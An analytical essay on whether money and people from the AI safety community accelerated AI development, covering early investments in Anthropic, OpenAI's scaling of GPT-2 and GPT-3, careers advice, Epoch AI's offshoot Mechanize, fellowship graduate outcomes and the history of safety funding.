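Suppose a start-up wants $100 million. Twenty investors who worry about AI could each put in $5 million, and venture funds would cover a shortfall of up to $50 million. If one of the twenty refuses, the company still gets its $100 million, but if all of them refuse, it gets only half. Job candidates would hardly notice one missing name, but they would notice if nobody known for worrying about AI had backed the company.

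Tallinn made the point using functional decision theory, under which a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He observed that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had in practice followed much the same policy as he did. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, did not want this support. He suspected that people's attitudes to risk, money and one another differ too much for their choices to be linked. Another commenter added that the theory could at best link the choices of people who already believed in it.

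The criticism does not depend on the theory, because investors can influence one another in ordinary ways, by talking, refusing in public or agreeing on a rule. Dai's refusal could have influenced others in 2021, but he kept it private until Anthropic was well established. Ellen would have preferred an agreement not to help another lab get started. He accepted that the safety community would then have lost the profits and, by alienating Anthropic's founders, its influence over them. Since venture capital was available, a boycott would probably have delayed the company by some months and made recruiting harder, but not stopped it.

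### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Anthropic would have done less to intensify competition if it had built powerful models for research and never sold anything better than its rivals' products. Some of its supporters believed this was the plan. In a comment that has since disappeared, Moskovitz wrote that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen had a long conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier to study them, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for others to move first.

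The company came closest to saying this in public in March 2023, when it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, deploying it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The next month, journalists obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a model the company kept private.

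When one critic later asked several Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's belief, some said the company had never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, though it might have been aiming to a couple of years earlier. The critic's possible explanations ranged from Moskovitz and Branwen reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei deliberately misleading them. The critic considered even an honest misunderstanding serious, because Anthropic was raising huge sums to build something dangerous.

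Amodei probably described something like a policy, since two well-informed people understood him much the same way. But nobody has produced a written promise. The March 2023 statement described what the company wanted and what it had already done, without binding its future actions.

For some time Anthropic's releases roughly matched what Branwen had heard. Claude 2, released in July 2023, could take in about three times as much text at once as ChatGPT but was otherwise weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Claude 3 Opus became a favourite of programmers. That October Anthropic was the first to release a model that could operate a computer's browser by itself. Ellen thought these products took AI in a dangerous direction, but accepted that none of them was a major advance on the state of the art.

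In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it had tested. Any investor who had counted on Anthropic to stay behind its rivals was mistaken. Such an investor could have asked for a written commitment to that effect in 2021, when the company was small. As with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the backers seem to have relied on the goodwill of people they knew.

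### What Anthropic has done for safety

Anthropic could have released Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and might then have set off the race itself. Tallinn credited Anthropic for waiting, and for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. He called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, even in the interview where he said his plan had failed.

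In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's precautions. This hope had some basis, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. Paul Christiano thought that even early versions of such policies meaningfully reduced risk and made effective regulation more likely, though they could not replace it. He was not a neutral judge, because he had recently joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Oliver Habryka objected to the policy's name because it implied that scaling up models responsibly was clearly possible.

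The trust, another of Anthropic's safeguards, has the legal power to appoint a majority of the directors. Ellen complained that it had used this power to choose people known for building large technology companies, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, and that no independent safety researcher had sat on the board since Muehlhauser left. An employee who joined in 2021 answered that the trust's control was real and would matter more as the financial stakes rose. But OpenAI's board used its legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned as CEO within days, so legal authority alone is not much reassurance.

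Anthropic's restraint in 2026 is better evidence. When it delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model, Tallinn told Hsu that this was the first serious counterexample to his belief that the labs could not regulate themselves. Tallinn had no direct part in the decision, but he hoped it would relieve the pressure on other companies. Anthropic also called publicly for a global pause in frontier development once AI systems can build their own successors. According to Fudan University, the response from the public and the industry fell short of what the company had expected. A lab at the frontier can delay something that matters and can expect governments to listen, which is the main argument for having a safety-minded lab there.

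Anthropic has also published a good deal of safety research, including work on how language models work internally. Ellen saw no breakthrough in it that could justify the speed-up. The employee from 2021 strongly disagreed with his account as a whole, and said he would have resigned years ago if he agreed with it.

In September 2026 another researcher, Jacob Coxon, did resign, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

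Hubinger had an incentive to present the research favourably, so his admission carries more weight than Ellen's criticism. Five years of work had not solved the central problem. It may still have reduced the risk, and the early investments needed to reduce it by only a fraction of a percentage point to make up for the lost days. Research, published safety policies and a delayed release could plausibly achieve that. It is much less clear that they also make up for adding a third leading lab to the race, because Anthropic's precautions help only as far as its rivals copy them, and its products push those rivals to move faster.

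### What the shares are worth

The May 2026 round valued Anthropic at more than the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI that March, and at more than 1,200 times its own valuation after the Series A. Early shareholders now own a smaller fraction of the company because it has issued many new shares. If a Series A investor's fraction has shrunk by two thirds, every $1 million invested in 2021 is now worth about $420 million.

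The size of Tallinn's stake is not public. Hsu told him that an AI system had estimated it at about $10 billion, and warned that this could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. In the same conversation, he said the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. If the $10 billion figure is roughly right, his stake could fund the whole AI safety field at its present size for more than ten years.

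An ordinary venture fund would have paid its profits to its own investors, so a replacement investor would not have provided these proceeds. They are a stronger defence of Tallinn's policy than his say in the company or the brief displacement of other investors' money.

So far, though, safety causes have received little compared with the value of the shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, granted $16 million in 2022, $41 million in 2024 and about $34 million in 2025. Tallinn has said about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the fund's list. One estimate puts his lifetime giving to AI safety at a little over $150 million, or about 1.5 percent of the $10 billion that Hsu mentioned. Some of that money came from other assets, since he has said cryptocurrency prices also affect how much he can give.

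FTX's investment was the largest early one by someone concerned about AI risk, but it has produced nothing for AI safety. The shares carried no votes. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to help repay creditors, which left no profit to donate. The investment probably did more than the Series A to speed Anthropic up.

Anthropic's founders may eventually give away more than its investors. In January 2026 all seven pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). By May each had a stake worth almost $8 billion, so the pledge was worth nearly $45 billion. But the founders did not reserve the money for AI safety, and Amodei wrote about the pledge in connection with extreme concentrations of wealth. Even a tenth of the money would cover more than four years of current spending on AI safety.

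All of this assumes that the donations do good. Tallinn told Hsu in 2024 that safety research is a "double-edged sword", because companies use almost every advance to make AI more capable. In 2026 he said he could be much surer of having an effect than of that effect being good. Profits from Anthropic could speed up AI a second time if he spends them on research with a large spillover into AI capabilities. Grants for regulation or public education carry less of that risk, and he has been moving towards them.

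Selling the shares is the more immediate difficulty. Asked in 2025 whether he had managed to take any profits out of Anthropic, Tallinn replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving. He admitted that if powerful AI was very close, his policy of investing and then redistributing the money "does not work too well". That weakens his argument that the shares are a kind of insurance. They gain most when AI advances fastest, which is also when he has the least time to sell them, make grants and wait for research results.

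## People who moved from safety into capabilities work

Other investors could have replaced most of the money that safety-minded donors gave to the labs. The salaries that Facebook and others were offering by 2016 suggest that researchers were harder to replace. Researchers also influence how a lab spends its money. At OpenAI, a small group of staff persuaded the company to devote an entire supercomputer to one language model.

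### Estimates of the staff's effect

Ryan Greenblatt made the highest published estimate in the 2023 discussion under Remmelt's list. He estimated that everyone at OpenAI with effective altruist or similar motives had together sped up AI by six months to three years. He said most people he talked to thought the effect was smaller, and he didn't explain how he reached his figure. He still guessed that these people had done more good than harm at OpenAI, through their influence and their safety work, though he didn't think their capabilities work was good in itself. Nick Laing was surprised that employing them rather than other people could have made so much difference.

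Paul Christiano guessed that his four years of work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by about four days, which makes Greenblatt's range look high. It would take about 40 people with Christiano's effect to bring it forward by six months, and about 250 for three years. Christiano already ranked his effect among the top hundred in the world, so it is hard to believe that one lab had 40 equally influential people who were all worried about AI.

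The two guesses can both be right only if a few people mattered far more than Christiano did. Adding an engineer to a project that would go ahead anyway saves some days. Someone who persuades a lab to bet on a method its rivals doubt may save a year or more, because a replacement would have needed the same unpopular opinion as well as the same skills. Most of the gap between the estimates depends on whether anyone at OpenAI persuaded it to make such a bet.

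Nobody who thinks the total effect was small seems to have put a number on it. Asya Bergal, who funds the training and recruitment of safety researchers at Coefficient Giving, comes closest in the discussion under her essay *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). A commenter had argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of such recruitment, it has probably done much more harm than good. Bergal doubted that the speed-up had lost the world much useful time, and thought that without the movement behind that recruitment, people would be facing the danger more blindly. Oliver Habryka, whose estimates of speed-ups are usually high, agreed that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must also credit it with decades of public warnings, but he found it plausible that the total effect was negative.

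Ryan Kidd, a co-director of the training programme MATS, thinks the harm was small for much the same reason as Christiano. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that if ChatGPT had come a year or two later, the extra safety research would have been "kind of insignificant". His point is about how much harm each lost day did, rather than how many days were lost.

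### GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3

The best candidate for such a decision is OpenAI's bet on very large language models. Alec Radford built the first GPT in 2018. It learned to predict the next word in a text, and few people outside the company noticed it. Dario Amodei, who oversaw safety research at OpenAI, wanted a language model because, after the backflip experiment, his researchers needed a program that people could talk to. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model capable of a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

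Radford and Amodei began working together. Radford collected more text, and safety researchers trained larger and larger models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was unconvinced by its robots and game-playing programs and wanted an AI system that could read books and answer questions about them. In April OpenAI's researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2. According to Hao, the model swayed him just enough for Microsoft's first $1 billion investment to go through.

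Amodei's friend Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked part-time at OpenAI, led a study of what larger models gain. Kaplan, Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and several colleagues published the results in January 2020 as "scaling laws". They measured a model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next word. When data and computing power were not the bottleneck, loss fell smoothly with the number of parameters, N:

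loss ∝ N^−0.076

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which OpenAI published in 2020, showed that a model ten times larger had a loss about 16 percent lower. Researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, but the OpenAI paper covered a huge range of model sizes and let anyone predict how much better a larger model would perform before paying to train it. That gave competitors a reason to spend more, which could speed up AI progress.

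For the next model, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a large number. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei insisted, with support from Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman. The result was GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper with Brown as first author. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

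Concern about safety is best documented for Amodei and Christiano, who worked on human feedback. Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish later left with Amodei to start Anthropic, which suggests they shared his views, though their views in 2019 are less well documented. Radford and Sutskever were not part of this group, and without them there might have been no GPT to scale up.

Amodei thought OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. The plan required OpenAI to keep its lead and keep the models private, and he controlled neither. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months, but it had already described its methods. Connor Leahy, who later founded Conjecture, which now warns against such accelerations, set about training his own copy. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers.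 Hao reports that Amodei and others felt Altman had let them believe they had a say in the release when he had already decided on it.

OpenAI's staff also applied the overhang argument to hardware, fearing that slow research would leave a growing stock of unused computing power. Christiano has since guessed that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. But large chip orders also lead manufacturers to make more chips, as Nvidia did, which partly replaces the spare hardware that was used up. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for a single year, when chip supply is nearly fixed, than for the decade that followed.

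Other companies were already building models larger than GPT-2. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google one with 11 billion that October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. A year after GPT-2, the largest model was therefore about eleven times its size. At that rate of growth, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did.

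The eight-month estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI's rivals were partly reacting to GPT-2. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no other company put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. Google's leaders turned down a proposal by Jeff Dean, the head of its research division, to pool computing power for one giant model, and Facebook's leaders refused their researchers' requests. Remmelt Ellen, who draws on Hao's book, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

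Hao is right about unlimited money, but her account understates how quickly others followed. Huawei reported a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, DeepMind one with 280 billion that December, and Google one with 540 billion in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Some of these rivals had help from people in the same circle. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to give the work more resources. DeepMind was therefore not an independent replacement for Amodei's group.

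A reasonable guess is that without the safety-minded staff, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived between eight months and two years later. Chips and algorithms would have kept improving, so later models would have made up some of the delay. If half the delay would have lasted, the group brought powerful AI forward by four months to a year, which overlaps with the bottom of Greenblatt's range. At the illustrative rate of risk, their other work had to remove 0.7 to 2 percentage points of risk to offset the speedup, several times more than any of the early grants or investments had to remove to offset theirs.

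Safety funders deserve only a small part of the blame. OpenAI paid these researchers, and Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before he turned to safety. He would probably have worked on large neural networks somewhere even if nobody had funded AI safety, though perhaps without colleagues who shared his worries and trusted him for that reason.

### Careers advice and the OpenAI job listings

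Safety funders have influenced the careers of many less prominent people. In 2023 Bergal's team asked a few hundred people, including lab employees and promising newcomers, to name the four things that had most influenced their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team funded, and 20 percent named the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The answers are people's own recollections, and the funder, which wanted to evaluate its own grants, chose whom to ask. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that careers advice makes no difference.

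The 80,000 Hours job board has long included posts at frontier labs. Ellen and other critics complained that it kept recommending the labs after the labs had stopped giving safety enough weight. One critic argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups publicly changed their minds, they would deter a few applicants and also make a whole community reconsider whether the labs deserved its help. Tallinn conceded the same point about investors.

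The dispute peaked in 2024. That May, the two leaders of OpenAI's alignment team resigned, and journalists revealed that the company had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. In July, Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board entirely.

Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. After the news in May, 80,000 Hours had stopped listing OpenAI jobs with only a loose connection to safety, and kept those in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless lab needs good security, because the world is better off if nobody steals its models.

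That argument is strong for security jobs, which do little to make a model more capable and may prevent a rival from stealing one. It is weaker for safety research. Christiano's work on human feedback would have passed the stricter test, and it became a large part of ChatGPT. A lab can also move people to other work after hiring them, and a job board cannot prevent that.

Safety staff may also be unable to change a lab from inside. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* had talked to people at several labs and found some desire for caution there. From OpenAI's staff, however, the commenter got the impression that "there's really no hope of changing the culture there". People at all the labs were more hopeful about writing standards that governments might later make compulsory. This is one person's impression of private conversations, but it undermines the claim that safety-minded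 recruits improve a lab's habits enough to make up for speeding it up.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A funder can also support people early in their careers outside the labs who later decide that faster AI is good. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, collects data on AI progress and tries to forecast it. Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), listed Epoch among the funder's successes and said the funder was proud of the growing recognition of Epoch's work.

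The review came out in March 2025. In April three members of Epoch's staff, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced that they had left to start Mechanize, a company that would produce simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", which they wanted as soon as possible. They expected automation to bring enormous wealth and a much higher standard of living. They had argued publicly for some time that the usual arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe were weak.

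*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that social media users reacted to Mechanize's announcement by attacking Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, and questioning Epoch's integrity. Epoch had shared the announcement and wished its former colleagues luck, which some people who worry about AI took as approval. Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's tests.

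Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote in reply to some of the critics that he had started Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the danger as he learned more. He now supported faster development "on net", though he worried about concentration of power and about people gradually losing their influence. He stressed that his staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's work. For example, two of the best-known warnings about rapid AI progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, relied heavily on that work.

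Critics disagreed about whether anyone had broken a promise. Some said Epoch had never been a safety organisation, so its staff had betrayed nobody. Others pointed out that it had sought donors and recruits on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers could reasonably assume that it shared their concerns. In February 2023 it had asked for funding to last until September 2025, and one commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change during such a period should offer to return unspent money. But donors who wanted accurate data had received it, and a research group that could never change its mind about AI risk would be a poor source of evidence.

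The founders' jobs at Epoch also gave them relevant experience. Testing an AI agent and training one with reinforcement learning both require a task, a simulated setting and an automatic way of marking the result. A lab can turn a test into a training environment by using the marks as a reward instead of using them to compare models. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on tests for AI agents, so it paid for skills and designs that could also help labs train such agents.

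Since its launch, Mechanize has focused on building these training environments, particularly for software engineering. The press reported in September 2025 that it was working with Anthropic. One of its investors defended the company by saying he worried much less about economically useful AI than about the labs' plan to build "geniuses in a data center". A reader replied that better training environments would help the labs with both.

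The speed-up is probably small, because several other companies sell training environments and the labs also build their own. If three people brought forward a tenth of all progress by a month, powerful AI would come about three days earlier, adding less than 0.02 points of risk. Even that assumption is generous for a start-up in a crowded market. The founders would also reject this measure, because they would count an earlier arrival as a benefit. Open Philanthropy could have asked Epoch's leaders more about their views, but a grant agreement could not have required them to stay worried about AI risk.

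### Where graduates of safety programmes work

The cases above are famous partly because they are unusual, so the programmes that funders pay to train new researchers provide better evidence. One of these, MATS, began in late 2021 and pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Berger reports that it trains more than 100 people a year. In 2023 its leaders accepted that such programmes might help the labs by attracting talented people who end up advancing capabilities. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, described this fear as real and important.

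In 2024, MATS surveyed graduates of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Forty-nine percent of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or in methods of controlling AI, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4 percent, reported working on capabilities. MATS also disclosed two others working on capabilities who had replied too late to be counted. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. The third was helping to create start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

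Christopher Clay examined a larger group in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using 647 public profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS. He found that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. He estimated, when asked, that 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, had gone to frontier labs, not counting those on safety teams.

| Source | People counted | In safety work | In capabilities work |
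|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 | 78 percent | 1.4 percent |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | 647 | about 80 percent | up to 4.5 percent at frontier labs |
| MATS career data, quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* | not given | 8 people | for every 1 person |

All three estimates are rough. Clay worked quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of safety work, and some of his 30 people may have jobs in law or operations. His figures also leave out people who took capabilities jobs at smaller companies. The MATS survey missed about 85 graduates, and people who had left the field had less reason to reply. If a fifth of those 85 had gone into capabilities, the true share would be about 11 percent, the same share that the 8-to-1 ratio implies.

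The labels also don't capture how safety work can speed up AI. Kidd himself said on The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people are more willing to use a powerful machine once they can steer it. A graduate who makes models more reliable at Anthropic may speed up AI more than one who works on pretraining at a weaker company, but a survey would count the first as a success and the second as a failure.

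Defenders of these programmes point to the small size of the safety field. One commenter on Bergal's essay imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. A programme that sent 500 people into each field would increase the number of capabilities researchers by 5 percent and safety researchers by 50 percent. But a better ratio doesn't guarantee less risk. Suppose that, because of diminishing returns, 5 percent more capabilities researchers speed up progress by 2.5 percent. Powerful AI that was ten years away would then arrive about three months sooner, and the 500 new safety researchers would have to reduce risk by about half a percentage point to compensate. They might well do so, and real programmes send a far smaller share of their graduates into capabilities work than in this example.

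Someone from MATS later guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 typical new capabilities researchers, though 10 would not be a crazy figure. With either number, a programme that sends eight graduates into safety for every one in capabilities does far more good than harm. But the guess covers only typical researchers, and some have far more influence than that. If a lab has 1,000 researchers and accounts for a tenth of all AI progress, its average researcher speeds up AI by less than an hour a year, whereas Amodei's group may have sped it up by months. A programme could therefore send most of its graduates into safety and still do harm through one exceptional graduate, and a survey of 72 people can't show how likely that is.

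### From capabilities into safety

Some people have moved in the opposite direction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose results set off the 2012 bidding, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Sutskever, who had directed OpenAI's work on large language models, helped lead its alignment team from 2023 and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligence without selling products along the way.

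Kidd could think of only one way to do safety research without helping anyone build more capable AI before it is ready: a completely trusted team working in secret with enormous resources. His interviewer thought this sounded like Sutskever's company. Kidd considered such a project very difficult, and if it succeeded technically, it would also be another lab racing to build superintelligence.

Training programmes may draw many lesser-known people away from capabilities work. In Clay's data, only 12.4 percent of participants had done an earlier safety fellowship, so most seem to have come from outside those programmes. Some would otherwise have taken ordinary jobs in AI. Drawing each of them away slows AI slightly, which counts against the speedup from people who left safety for capabilities. Nobody has counted how many there are, and Clay had not found a way to study what participants would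 have done without a fellowship, though he wanted to.

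## Why safety funders spent slowly between 2015 and 2024

Safety funders said at the time that they spent slowly mostly because they lacked the staff to find and judge grants and thought few good projects existed. People who defend the slow spending say that more money might have sped up AI, but no large funder appears to have cited that risk as a main reason for declining or delaying safety grants.

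### How much they spent

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a research grant programme, mostly with Elon Musk's money. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million, according to its later review (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its identifiable grants for AI risk came to about $6.6 million in 2016, most of it for a new research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and about $38 million in 2017, including a three-year grant of $30 million to OpenAI. That grant made up nearly two thirds of what Open Philanthropy committed from 2015 to 2017. The other recipients shared about $16 million, or a little over $5 million a year.

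*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, collects figures for later years from funders' grant databases and earlier estimates. The totals from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | about $6.6 million | Open Philanthropy |
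| 2017 | about $38 million | Open Philanthropy, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2019 | about $40 million | All effective altruist funders |
| 2022 | about $73 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | about $46 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $168 million | Open Philanthropy, on a broader definition |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same funder, now Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's expected total |

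The figures from 2024 onwards include security and work to build up the field, so part of the jump after 2023 comes from a change of definition. Technical safety research alone received about $50 million in 2024. Single-year figures can also mislead, because Open Philanthropy often made large grants that covered several years.

Other funders were smaller. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $7 million to AI safety in 2022 and $30 million in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million in 2023. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million between February and August 2022, nearly half as much as Open Philanthropy gave in the whole year. By then a funder could clearly spend faster. But the fund collapsed with FTX that November, and some of its grantees never received the money it had promised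 them.

Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly totals for 2015 to 2021 and found growth of about $9 million a year. Without the OpenAI grant, which came early in that period and makes growth look slower than it was, the figure would be about $10.5 million. That is still slow for a funder whose main backer was worth more than $12 billion. Grilo's trend implied $105 million in 2025, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected $70 million. Actual commitments that year, counted under the broader definition, were more than three times Grilo's figure.

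AI safety also received a small share of Open Philanthropy's giving, about $336 million (12 percent) of the $2.8 billion the funder had given away by the end of 2024. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, roughly a third of it to AI safety.

Spending has since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. It expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, and $100 million from Macroscopic, up from $30 million. Macroscopic is the new name of the Center for Emerging Risk Research, one of Anthropic's first investors. Some of this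 money may appear twice in the estimates, because funders give to one another.

### Karnofsky's reasons in 2016

When Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority, he promised mainly his senior staff's time, which he thought was scarcer than money. He warned that "it could be a long time" before his organisation recommended large sums. He saw few grants that his staff could investigate and recommend quickly, so he planned to spend much of the year talking to researchers, looking for technical problems worth funding and studying how earlier philanthropists had helped new fields grow.

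The fear of doing harm also slowed him down. One of his principles was to take a lot of advice and reflect before making major grants, because well-meant actions in this field could easily backfire. Over about two months, his team asked 35 AI researchers they did not already know well for their views, and spoke to 25. He also said that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's programme if its own non-technical staff had needed to choose the winners. People are therefore right to cite the 2016 post as evidence that funders worried about backfire, although he was worried about something other than faster AI.

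He feared alarmist press coverage, hostility from researchers, and that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention to it. That attention could provoke early regulation, which might slow useful AI systems or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that backing research that leading AI researchers didn't support could make people take the whole subject less seriously.

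Karnofsky discussed the pace of AI twice in the post. He wrote that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions, and that rapid and unexpected progress would make it harder for society to prepare. He ended with a list of his main reservations, which included doubts about his forecasts, the risk of an "echo chamber" and the possibility that serious accidents would be easy to prevent. He did not mention anywhere in the post that safety funding, including his own grants, might speed up AI.

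He described Musk's funding of OpenAI as money for reducing AI risk. If he had worried that safety money would speed up AI, he would probably have said more about Musk paying for a new AI lab.

The omission fits Karnofsky's other beliefs. He expected AI progress to be good on the whole. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, but thought it could be over a century away. To someone with these views, a grant that brought AI forward by a few weeks would have seemed harmless or even slightly beneficial.

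### Too few staff and disappointing results

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explained that it was not convinced by MIRI's approach to AI safety and found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. The doubts it described were about whether the research would help, not whether it would make AI more capable. A year later, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

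Coefficient Giving still explains its early years in much the same way, recalling in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the field was new and that "there weren't many obvious interventions to make".

By 2022 there were more projects to fund, but money and staff had become scarce. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments in its programme on global catastrophic risks, which covers both AI and pandemics, and lifted the pause early in 2023. After FTX collapsed, it also required more expected benefit per dollar from each grant. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX years, by which he meant waste and damage to reputations.

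FTX's collapse also gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more. It had expected the FTX Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and losing the fund more than halved the money it expected to reach the field. Berger assumed that each 1 percent cut in a field's funding makes the next dollar about 1 percent more useful, which implied that the next dollar was now more than twice as useful. He planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but did not yet have the staff to do it. Between 2019 and 2022, the programme's grants had grown more than sevenfold while its staff had only doubled, so each person was responsible for at least three times as much money. Berger concluded that he and his colleagues had hired too slowly.

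Open Philanthropy was also slow to act on lead poisoning, where there was no risk of speeding up a dangerous technology. It had considered working on the problem since 2019 and received a commissioned report on it in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start a serious programme. Berger said that each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable, but that together they caused "a painfully long delay". This suggests that much of the slowness on AI came from how Open Philanthropy made decisions in general.

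In March 2025 Berger said that the roughly $50 million committed to technical safety research in 2024 was "too slow", and that the organisation should have expanded this work earlier and was now catching up. One main reason he gave was difficulty hiring qualified senior people. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, moved to other work in 2024, and a colleague, Peter Favaloro, took over late in the year after a search for an experienced outsider failed. The other reason was disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. Berger thought he and his colleagues had been slow to see that better AI systems were making such research more productive, since researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

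These are reasons to think that a grant would achieve little or that nobody had time to make it, not that it would do harm. Open Philanthropy's grants also suggest that its main worry was not faster AI. It spent $25 million on tests for AI agents, half as much as it committed to technical safety research in 2024. Labs can also use these tests in training, so a funder with that worry would have been especially careful about paying for them. But the grants had a good safety purpose too, since governments and labs use some of the tests to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

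Smaller funders were short of money, whereas Open Philanthropy had money but too few people to give it away. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had more projects to support than it could fund, and it estimated that it could use about $450,000 a month more. Its managers would have had little reason to ask for more money if they had thought that safety grants were likely to backfire.

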